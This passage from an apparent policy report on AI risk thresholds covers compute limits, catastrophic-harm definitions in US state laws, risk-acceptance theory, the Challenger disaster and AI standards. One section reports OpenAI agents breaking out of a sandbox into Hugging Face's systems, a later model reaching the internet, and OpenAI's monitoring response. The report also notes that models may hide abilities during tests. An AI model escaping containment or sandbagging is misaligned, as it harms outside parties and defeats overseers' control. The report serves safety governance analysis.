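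A line at 10²⁶ would also catch too many models for that purpose before the end of 2028, according to the forecast above. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the line twice a year or moving it automatically, for instance by keeping it at a tenth of the largest known training run. With an automatic rule like this, one company could raise the line for everyone by training an enormous model. If the largest run grew from 5 × 10²⁶ to 15 × 10²⁶ operations, the line would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 15 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would no longer cover models between those two lines, though they would be as dangerous as before.

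The Commission has been slow to decide whether to update the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February listed a review of the threshold as a priority. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for general-purpose models continue as planned and mentions no change to the compute figure.

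### How 10²⁶ outlived the order that introduced it

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls Biden's order the first real-world example of a compute threshold. The order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", and any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³. Companies had to tell the government about such training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, so the figures were provisional.

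The order did not explain its compute thresholds. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls 10²⁶ arbitrary. Others have inferred, plausibly, that the White House wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. By the estimates above, 10²⁶ was about four and a half times the compute used to train GPT-4, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that reached it.

The order's reporting threshold for computing clusters also fits this reading. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the order imposed reporting duties for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, if their networks were fast enough. A cluster at that speed would need a million seconds, or less than 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. The drafters may have chosen the two numbers to match, but that is also an inference.

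President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number was already in use elsewhere. In California, Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 used it in 2024 to define the models it would cover. The Biden administration used it again in early 2025 in a framework for controlling the spread of advanced AI. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopted it later that year.

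The California bills repeat the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which is strong evidence of copying. The number was originally a temporary threshold for reporting to the federal government, and it now helps determine which companies must publish safety frameworks under state law.

### Deaths, injuries and dollars

State legislators needed numbers to define which harms were catastrophic, as well as which models their laws covered. The table lists the definitions of catastrophic harm in the order legislators passed them.

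| Law | Training compute | Financial test for coverage | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | More than 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (June 2025) | More than 10²⁶ | Computing cost above $100 million | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
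| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | More than 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the main duties | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | More than 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the main duties | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

SB 1047 defined "critical harms" to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected, among other things, that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and said smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

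SB 53, which he signed a year later, still used the 10²⁶ threshold, but it dropped the condition about training costs and reserved most of its duties for companies with large revenues. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

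New York's legislature first set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the lower figure of 50. Hochul said she wanted a common benchmark among the leading technology states. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

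New York therefore has a documented reason for using California's numbers, but the text of SB 53 doesn't explain why California chose 50 people instead of 100, or twice the damage that SB 1047 required. The limits for people and property do not seem to come from a common measure of harm. New York's first version set them at 100 people and $1 billion, or $10 million per person. The final version lowered the first limit to 50 people and kept the second at $1 billion, which doubled the ratio to $20 million per person. This calculation is crude because injuries count as well as deaths, but a legislature using one estimate of the cost of a casualty would have changed both limits together.

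These numbers set how bad an incident must be, but not how probable it must be for the risk to become unacceptable, so a company has to decide for itself what makes a risk "material". The harm must also come from a "single incident", so one attack that seriously injures 60 people is large enough to qualify, but ten unrelated attacks that each kill 20 are not.

SB 53 also has a baseline, which is pre-AI but not tied to a year. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that the public can find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. SB 1047 had a weaker version, which excluded information available from sources other than the models it covered. Under that wording, a developer could have pointed to a smaller AI model that already gave the same advice, which SB 53 doesn't allow.

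### The case for a rough filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the numbers are crude. They argue that a crude threshold is acceptable if it only determines who must assess a model's risk, because the assessment then determines which safeguards the model needs. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to pay for an assessment. A more accurate test of danger would require the same evaluations that the law is meant to trigger.

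Compute also has practical advantages over other measures. Companies plan large training runs, so they can estimate the total compute before they begin. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run starts that a model will pass the threshold. A regulator that waits for test results learns about a model only after it exists. And because computation costs money, the threshold spares most universities and small firms.

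JOLT Digest accepts that the criteria should be clear, since a test with several vague parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them and discourage innovation. But it questions whether compute is the right measure.

Shared figures also make compliance easier. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations can tell from one calculation that both California's and New York's definitions cover it, and can largely reuse its work for one state in the other. But sharing a figure also spreads its flaws, so if the 10²⁶ threshold misses an important group of models, neither state's definition will cover them.

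The defence works best where officials can correct the filter's mistakes. In the EU, developers can contest the presumption for an individual model, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. California relies on changing the definitions. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

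### Why compute is becoming a worse guide

More computation generally makes a language model better at predicting text, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable, which can make them more dangerous. Each of these relationships is approximate. Erben and colleagues write that compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any one task. Safety thresholds usually concern a single task, such as help with a virus.

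Efficiency gains further weaken the link between compute and ability. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and just over 6 × 10²⁴ in 2027, which is below even the EU's threshold. Legislators would have to lower the threshold to keep catching models with that ability, but France, Germany, and Erben and colleagues want to raise it. A regulator would need to raise the threshold over time if it wants to study the newest models, and lower it if it wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability.

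An early draft of SB 1047 tried to tie the law to a fixed level of ability by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Legislators dropped that clause before the final vote.

Thresholds based on training compute also leave out the computation a model uses to answer questions. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before answering, and allowing more computation per question can improve their answers. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations might therefore outperform one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ that answers at once, yet only the second would fall under the EU's presumption. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, before these reasoning models appeared. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that compute thresholds may quickly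 become a poor proxy for risk and objects that they abandon the principle of treating different technologies alike.

Companies may also evade a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three ways to do so: distillation (training one model on another's outputs), fine-tuning, and splitting a training run into parts that are reported separately. It finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to check what companies report. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing hardware-based and model-based estimates, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The second check would also cast suspicion on honest developers with very efficient methods.

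The US government has since tried a different kind of threshold. An executive order of June 2026 (published with comments by CNAS, 2026, a Washington think tank) requires agencies to test models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine a threshold from the results. This measures a dangerous ability directly, but the tests are classified, so only people with access to them can judge whether the new threshold is in a sensible place. With the earlier threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a company could work out whether it had passed it, and outsiders could make a fair guess.

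## What a record of past releases can and cannot show

A company assumes that earlier decisions were sound when it measures its new model against an old one, and so does a legislature when it borrows another state's threshold. Writers on technological risk have argued since the 1960s about how far to trust past practice. Some hold that people's choices show which risks they will tolerate, or that people learn more from small failures than from analysis. Critics reply that people often accept risks they don't understand, and that a run of good outcomes is weak evidence about rare disasters.

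### Accepted risks as a measure of tolerance

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used accident statistics to estimate the acceptable level of risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that society had reached, through trial and error, a roughly satisfactory balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. A researcher could then infer that balance from the statistics without asking people's opinions. Economists call this method revealed preference.

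Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in money. He found that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from things others impose on them, such as power stations. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could carry about eight times the risk. By his count, conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and he used that figure as a criterion for nuclear power.

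Starr's method relies almost entirely on precedent, and it gives regulators a number they can use. Starr himself warned that it can't distinguish what is best for society from what society has traditionally accepted. The results also change a great deal depending on the assumptions and how the data are handled. The method needs a long record of deaths, and no such record exists for biological attacks planned with an AI model.

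### The case for learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky valued experience mainly because people learn from it. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything new without first proving it harmless. Nobody can prove that a truly new technology is harmless, since many of its faults appear only in use. The rule also leads to deaths when it blocks inventions that would have prevented other harms. Wildavsky compared the dilemma to jogging. A runner is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than in an armchair, but regular exercise lowers the risk overall.

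He recommended many small trials and quick correction of the errors they reveal. A society that works this way also gets better at coping with surprises, an ability he called resilience. He still favoured prevention for dangers that experts can predict well and know how to avert.

OpenAI makes a similar argument for releasing its models in steps. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive at a single moment, so it treated early models such as GPT-2 with far more caution than their abilities seemed to need. It now expects continuous progress and sees learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives the public and governments time to adapt.

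In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on AI, with the size of the next step depending on what developers have learned. InfoCom reports that the limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grows. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

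The philosopher Robert Goodin, an opponent of nuclear power, argued that trial and error is appropriate only where errors are likely to be small and people can recognise and correct them quickly. A chatbot's bad cooking advice meets both conditions, but an epidemic that someone started with a model's help would meet neither. Investigators might never learn that the attacker had used a model.

### Agreement on cases without agreement on theory

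Precedent can also help people who disagree about values reach decisions. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on the outcome of a case, and on a modest reason for it, while disagreeing about the deeper theory. They can then decide the next case by asking whether it resembles the first, without having to settle whether welfare or rights matter more.

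A committee on AI safety could do the same. Suppose one member wants to minimise expected deaths and another believes that companies have no right to impose grave risks on strangers, whatever the benefits. They may never agree on a tolerable number of deaths a year, but they could still agree that a particular model that can talk a novice through making a nerve agent must keep strong safeguards, and then compare later models with it.

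But any two models are alike in some ways and different in others, so the committee needs at least a low-level principle for deciding which similarities count. If its members never discussed whether they objected to the weapon's lethality or to how little skill the user needed, they won't know how to judge a model that can help only experts build an equally lethal weapon. Sunstein also accepts that people can agree on a wrong answer.

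### Why past acceptance does not make a risk acceptable

*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues, contains a detailed critique of Starr's kind of reasoning. They divide the methods for deciding how safe is safe enough into three approaches:

- **Professional judgement.** Technical experts weigh the risks and benefits, guided by their experience and the standards of their profession.
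- **Bootstrapping.** Society takes the risks it has lived with as the standard for new ones. Starr's method belongs here.
- **Formal analysis.** Analysts break the decision into parts, estimate each part and combine the results, as in cost-benefit analysis.

AI developers use all three. They rely on professional judgement when a threshold depends on the word "significantly", on bootstrapping when they use 2021 as a baseline, and on formal analysis when they derive a threshold.

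The central objection to bootstrapping is that nobody accepts a risk in isolation. People choose between options, each with its own risks, benefits and other drawbacks. A town may put up with a dirty power station because the alternative is no electricity. Once a cleaner source is available, the same pollution may be unacceptable, even though the town accepted it before.

People may also have accepted a risk without knowing about it or having any way to refuse. Workers handled asbestos for decades before most of them learned that it damaged their lungs. In other cases, one group bears the risk while another benefits. An analyst who counts all this as acceptance builds past ignorance and unfairness into the new standard. Analysts who use bootstrapping also usually assess one technology at a time, so they can miss risks that add up, as risks can over successive releases of a model.

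In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff and several co-authors tested Starr's assumption that society had already found a satisfactory balance between risk and benefit. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought that current risks were too high, and saw little relationship between an activity's existing risk and its benefit. A small group from one organisation can't represent the public, but its answers are hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption.

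The objection applies strongly to AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, which shows that people find them useful. But few users could say how likely a model is to help someone start an epidemic, and the victims would include people who had never used a chatbot.

Fischhoff and colleagues also find faults in the other two approaches. Experts know how a technology works, but this gives them no special authority over how much harm others should tolerate, and their employers may have a stake in the answer. Formal analysis looks more objective than it is. Analysts can overlook a way for the system to fail, and their choice of what to count and how to value it can determine the result. Fischhoff and colleagues conclude that no approach is adequate by itself and that the choice among them should depend on the problem.

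Some critics of AI developers nevertheless want much more formal analysis. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities. They want the estimates to include dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Any estimate for such dangers is bound to be a guess, which is the sort of weakness that *Acceptable Risk* describes. Collman and colleagues argue that a published guess is still better than a hidden one, because others can criticise it and the company can update it. Anthropic's regular risk reports partly meet this demand by including estimates of absolute risk.

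### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped past two rubber rings, called O-rings, that should have sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how engineers and managers had come to accept damage to these seals over several years.

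The designers assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings at all. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned about a twentieth of an inch into one of them. Engineers investigated, and tests suggested that a ring would still seal with damage nearly twice as deep. They concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Vaughan describes how engineers then repeated this sequence. They noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched.

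Each safe return made the damage easier to accept the next time. Engineers came to expect damage that had surprised them in 1981, and began to worry only when it exceeded what they had seen before. After gas burned through a primary ring on a flight in April 1985, managers formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

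She finds that the people involved mostly followed the rules, documented their reasoning and believed the shuttle was safe to fly, contrary to the popular story of reckless managers who broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Pressure to launch affected what seemed normal to those involved, and the way information about the seals was presented to senior officials made the problem look routine. Replacing a few bad managers would therefore not have been enough.

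On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. They had seen the worst leakage past a primary seal on the coldest earlier flight, when the joint was at about 12 °C. NASA managers pointed out that a warm flight had suffered damage too, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later included the undamaged flights and found damage on only three of the 20 flights with joints at 19 °C or warmer, but on all four of the colder ones. The engineers had mostly looked at flights with damage, and the pattern was hard to see from those alone.

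The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to treating the depth of the damage as a safety margin. The design called for no damage, so any damage meant the engineers didn't fully understand how the joint worked. The same objection would apply to an AI developer that sees a model try to get around its restrictions, notes that no harm followed, and records the attempt as normal behaviour for the next model.

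### How much a clean record proves

Suppose there had been no warning signs, and each release had the same probability *p* of leading to a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of *n* releases without a disaster would then be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

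| Trials without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the rate (3/*n*) |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12.5% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row is the shuttle's record before *Challenger*. Feynman reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Twenty-four safe flights could not support the managers' figure, which would have needed about 300,000 of them. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5 per cent.

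A company with 60 releases without a disaster can't rule out a 5 per cent chance of disaster per release at the usual level of confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 such releases, which would take 7,500 years at four a year.

The bound is the highest rate that is reasonably possible given the record, and the true rate may be far lower. Sixty releases would pass without a disaster about 55 per cent of the time if the rate were 1 per cent, 94 per cent of the time if it were 1 in 1,000, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it were 1 in 10,000. The record is therefore some evidence against a rate of 1 per cent, but it hardly helps to choose between the two lower rates. Someone who at first gave 1 per cent and 1 in 10,000 a 50 per cent chance each should still give the higher rate about a 35 per cent chance after 60 releases without a disaster.

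Conversations with one model aren't independent trials, because they all share its flaws, so a developer can't get billions of independent trials by counting conversations instead of releases. Most conversations are also with people who don't want to hurt anyone. For a weapons threshold, the relevant trials are attempts by people who want to cause mass harm and could carry out the rest of the plan. Nobody knows how many such attempts there have been, and there may have been none.

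The calculation also assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, or 10 per cent after 60 releases. This matters little for a catastrophe, which people would probably notice even if they didn't learn the cause, but much more for stolen model parameters or an agent that quietly exceeds its permissions.

Records of past releases are much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Running 300 independent tests is practical, and if none produces a failure, that is good evidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. But safety thresholds mostly concern harms for which even a 1 per cent rate would be intolerable.

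### Why rising capability weakens the inference

The rule of 3/*n* assumes that *p* stays the same from one trial to the next. AI developers try to make every model more capable than the last, so this assumption is wrong unless safeguards improve at least as fast.

Suppose the probability of disaster rises by 10 per cent with each release. Sixty releases without a disaster are then compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a 28 per cent chance of disaster on the next one, compared with 5 per cent if the risk were constant. The early models were so much less dangerous than the latest that the absence of disasters among them is hardly any evidence about the next release. All 60 releases together provide only about as much evidence as 11 releases at constant risk.

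Past releases are weaker evidence about a model with a sudden new ability than about one whose abilities have grown steadily. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the company had released no earlier models with that ability (*n* = 0), however many others it had released. Similarly, when *Challenger* launched, its joints were far colder than on any of the 24 earlier shuttle flights.

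Testing before release can partly make up for a missing record, because developers can look for new abilities directly. But Collman and colleagues point out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to draw out abilities the test missed. They add that a very capable model may be able to hide its abilities during a test. If so, a reassuring result is least trustworthy just after a large jump in capability, when the developer most needs to rely on it.

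Better safeguards could offset rising capability, but a developer that claims this needs evidence about the safeguards themselves, such as how often attackers get past them. The absence of past disasters isn't such evidence, because weak models would have caused few disasters even with poor safeguards.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment, or sandbox, and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had been relying partly on sandboxes to keep models under control during research. Business Today reports that OpenAI realised from the incident that its safety assumptions were not strong enough.

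OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, but OpenAI did more in practice. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on their main runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It considered these its riskiest work because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. It did not monitor every training run and test in which a model used tools.

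A history of less capable models staying inside their sandboxes would have made the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring look reasonable, though OpenAI doesn't justify the gaps by citing past experience. That history became much weaker evidence once models were good at breaking into computer systems.

In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. OpenAI had not designated Sol as Critical, so this requirement goes beyond the 2025 framework. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated systems for investigation. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are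 expected to pause the work.

OpenAI also began to require stronger isolation wherever software runs model-written code, and more separation from the internet, so that a single failure would not let a model out. It now wants stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it made some of these changes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer.

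These precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation it uses to run the monitored models. A company that has had no serious incident will find that expense hard to justify, which is one reason why a record without serious incidents tends to weaken both the precautions and confidence that they are needed.

The new arrangements soon failed once as well, when a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. According to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.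 Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument that has to give positive evidence of safety.

By November, OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, and it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It had also extended monitoring to all internal uses of frontier models with tools. Teams of its strongest models now try to break out of the research systems, so that the company can test whether those systems contain models with current abilities instead of relying on how well they contained earlier ones.

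Wildavsky could have cited this episode in support of his argument. OpenAI made errors, then found and corrected them within months, and the harm was far short of a catastrophe. But some of the harm fell on an outside company, Hugging Face, and the errors were small partly by luck, since nobody had chosen that company as a safe place to make them.

Past releases may also have had more problems than the record showed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, and ITPro doesn't say how many of the incidents came before July. If many did, OpenAI had evidence against its assumptions before the breach, as NASA had with its damaged seals. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal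 systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will see records of flagged behaviour and of OpenAI's interventions, which should help outsiders find out how many near misses there have been.

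## Industry practice and formal standards

A company that relies on its past releases can cite only its own record. When several companies follow the same practice, each can also cite the others, and a committee may eventually write the practice into a formal standard. The EU's rules and California's SB 53 both refer to standards and best practice, so what developers already do can affect what is expected of them under the law.

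### How a practice becomes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, publish the main international standards on AI. Their members are national bodies, such as Germany's DIN. An ISO standard normally goes through five stages:

1. Proposal. The members of the responsible committee vote on whether to take up a subject. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five members must promise to provide experts.
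2. Drafting. A working group of experts writes a first text.
3. Committee review. The committee's members comment, and the experts revise the text until they reach consensus.
4. Enquiry. All ISO members have 12 weeks to vote and comment. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.
5. Publication. ISO publishes the standard, after another vote if the experts have made technical changes.

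ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group concerned, so it does not require unanimity. Developing a standard can take about three years. ISO then reviews its standards every five years, while the IEC's review period ranges from 3 to 12 years, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025).

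CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, work in a similar way. They have national members in 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Once they adopt a European standard, every member must publish it unchanged as a national standard.

European standards can also have legal effect. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each published standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Listing creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough.

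The European work has run late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced that AI standards could skip the final vote if the enquiry was positive. The committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. CEN-CENELEC called this an exceptional and temporary measure. It saves time, but companies may have to work with a standard that has known, uncorrected faults.

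### Who writes the standards and what they use as evidence

National bodies nominate the experts, who come from companies, consultancies, universities, government agencies, and groups representing consumers or workers. The standards bodies generally do not pay them, so an expert needs an employer willing to cover the time and travel. A large technology company can afford this more easily than a small charity.

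Outsiders have complained that the standard-setting process is not transparent enough. The complainant in one European Ombudsman case had met Commission officials in January 2025, while finishing a report on AI standardisation. The complainant had questions about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the diversity of the experts in JTC 21. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman announced on 27 November that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to improve transparency.

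Standards committees seldom run their own experiments. Their experts draw on current practice, earlier standards, published research and accident reports, then negotiate a text that no important group still opposes.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) takes its approach to acceptable risk from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. The draft requires providers of AI systems to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 places the same duty on manufacturers in almost the same words. JTC 21, the committee that wrote the draft, acknowledges that it worked from established principles of product safety.

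That is a reasonable starting point for an AI system that reads X-rays, because its maker can list the intended uses and likely misuses. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list everything people will do with it.

### How the official definitions refer to experience

ISO and the IEC define their vocabulary in Guide 2. It defines a standard as a product of consensus that a recognised body has approved and that provides rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. A note adds that standards should be based on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Guide 2 defines the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" that is based on consolidated findings from the same three sources.

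Both definitions therefore include accumulated experience, but only if it is "consolidated", which roughly means that other people have tested a finding and most experts accept it. Engineers have many such findings about the strength of steel. For frontier AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al.) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus. A committee will therefore have to either leave out many of the dangers that developers now worry about or rely on evidence that experts still dispute.

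ISO 14971 explains that the state of the art means what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. JTC 21's draft directs providers to take the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into account when deciding whether an AI system is suitable for sale. A provider could therefore defend a risk partly by precedent, on the grounds that accepted products carry a similar one, even though the draft also calls for objective criteria.

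### Where AI standards stand

ISO and the IEC published two of their best-known AI standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to manage its AI by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, carrying out internal audits and correcting the faults it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does so. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks by adapting ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard. Both mainly address narrower systems than today's frontier models.

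EN 18286 is the EU's first standard written specifically for the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as setting out how AI providers should manage quality. The same catalogue entry records that a formal approval vote closed in June 2026, so this standard apparently did not skip that step. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

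JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 under development, including the risk-management standard, according to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The risk-management draft refers to another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, which covers how AI systems should keep logs. *prEN 18229-1* went out for enquiry in May 2026, with publication listed for May 2027.

These delays have already affected the law. When the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said standards and guidelines had to be in place first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

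Even when JTC 21 finishes its current programme, its standards will not cover the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes the standards as a way to meet the separate requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. For the general-purpose model duties, the Act lets companies rely on the Code of Practice until a suitable European standard exists.

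Much of the work on frontier models has taken place outside the standards committees. Ziosi and colleagues point to technical guidance from the Frontier Model Forum and the UK's AI Security Institute, a US government profile for generative AI, and a proposal by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI. Such documents can be revised quickly but lack the formal consensus behind an ISO standard.

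The table shows who decides how much risk is acceptable under the main documents.

| Document | Covers | Status | Who sets the acceptable level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing AI risks | Guidance, published in 2023 | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing an organisation's AI work | Requirements, published in 2023 | The organisation |
| prEN 18228 | Managing the risks of AI systems | Draft, May 2026 | The provider |
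| Code of Practice, safety chapter | General-purpose models with systemic risk | In use since 2025 | The company that signs it |

None of the four standards gives a number for acceptable risk. Suppose one provider tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance a year that its system kills someone, and another tolerates one in a million. Both could conform to the European draft if they follow the required process and can support their choices with evidence, even though the first accepts a thousand times the risk. Similarly, a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would have shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, but not that its threshold is set at a safe level.

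### Best practice and state of the art in the EU's Code

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted in working groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, uses "state of the art" in a more demanding sense. Its glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best for assessing and reducing that risk at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice".

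Suppose developers agree that expert red-teaming is the best way to look for dangerous biological knowledge, and a university group then shows that a new technique finds abilities red-teaming misses. Under the Code, red-teaming is still best practice, and the new technique is the state of the art. Under ISO 14971, red-teaming would probably count as the state of the art because experts generally accept it.

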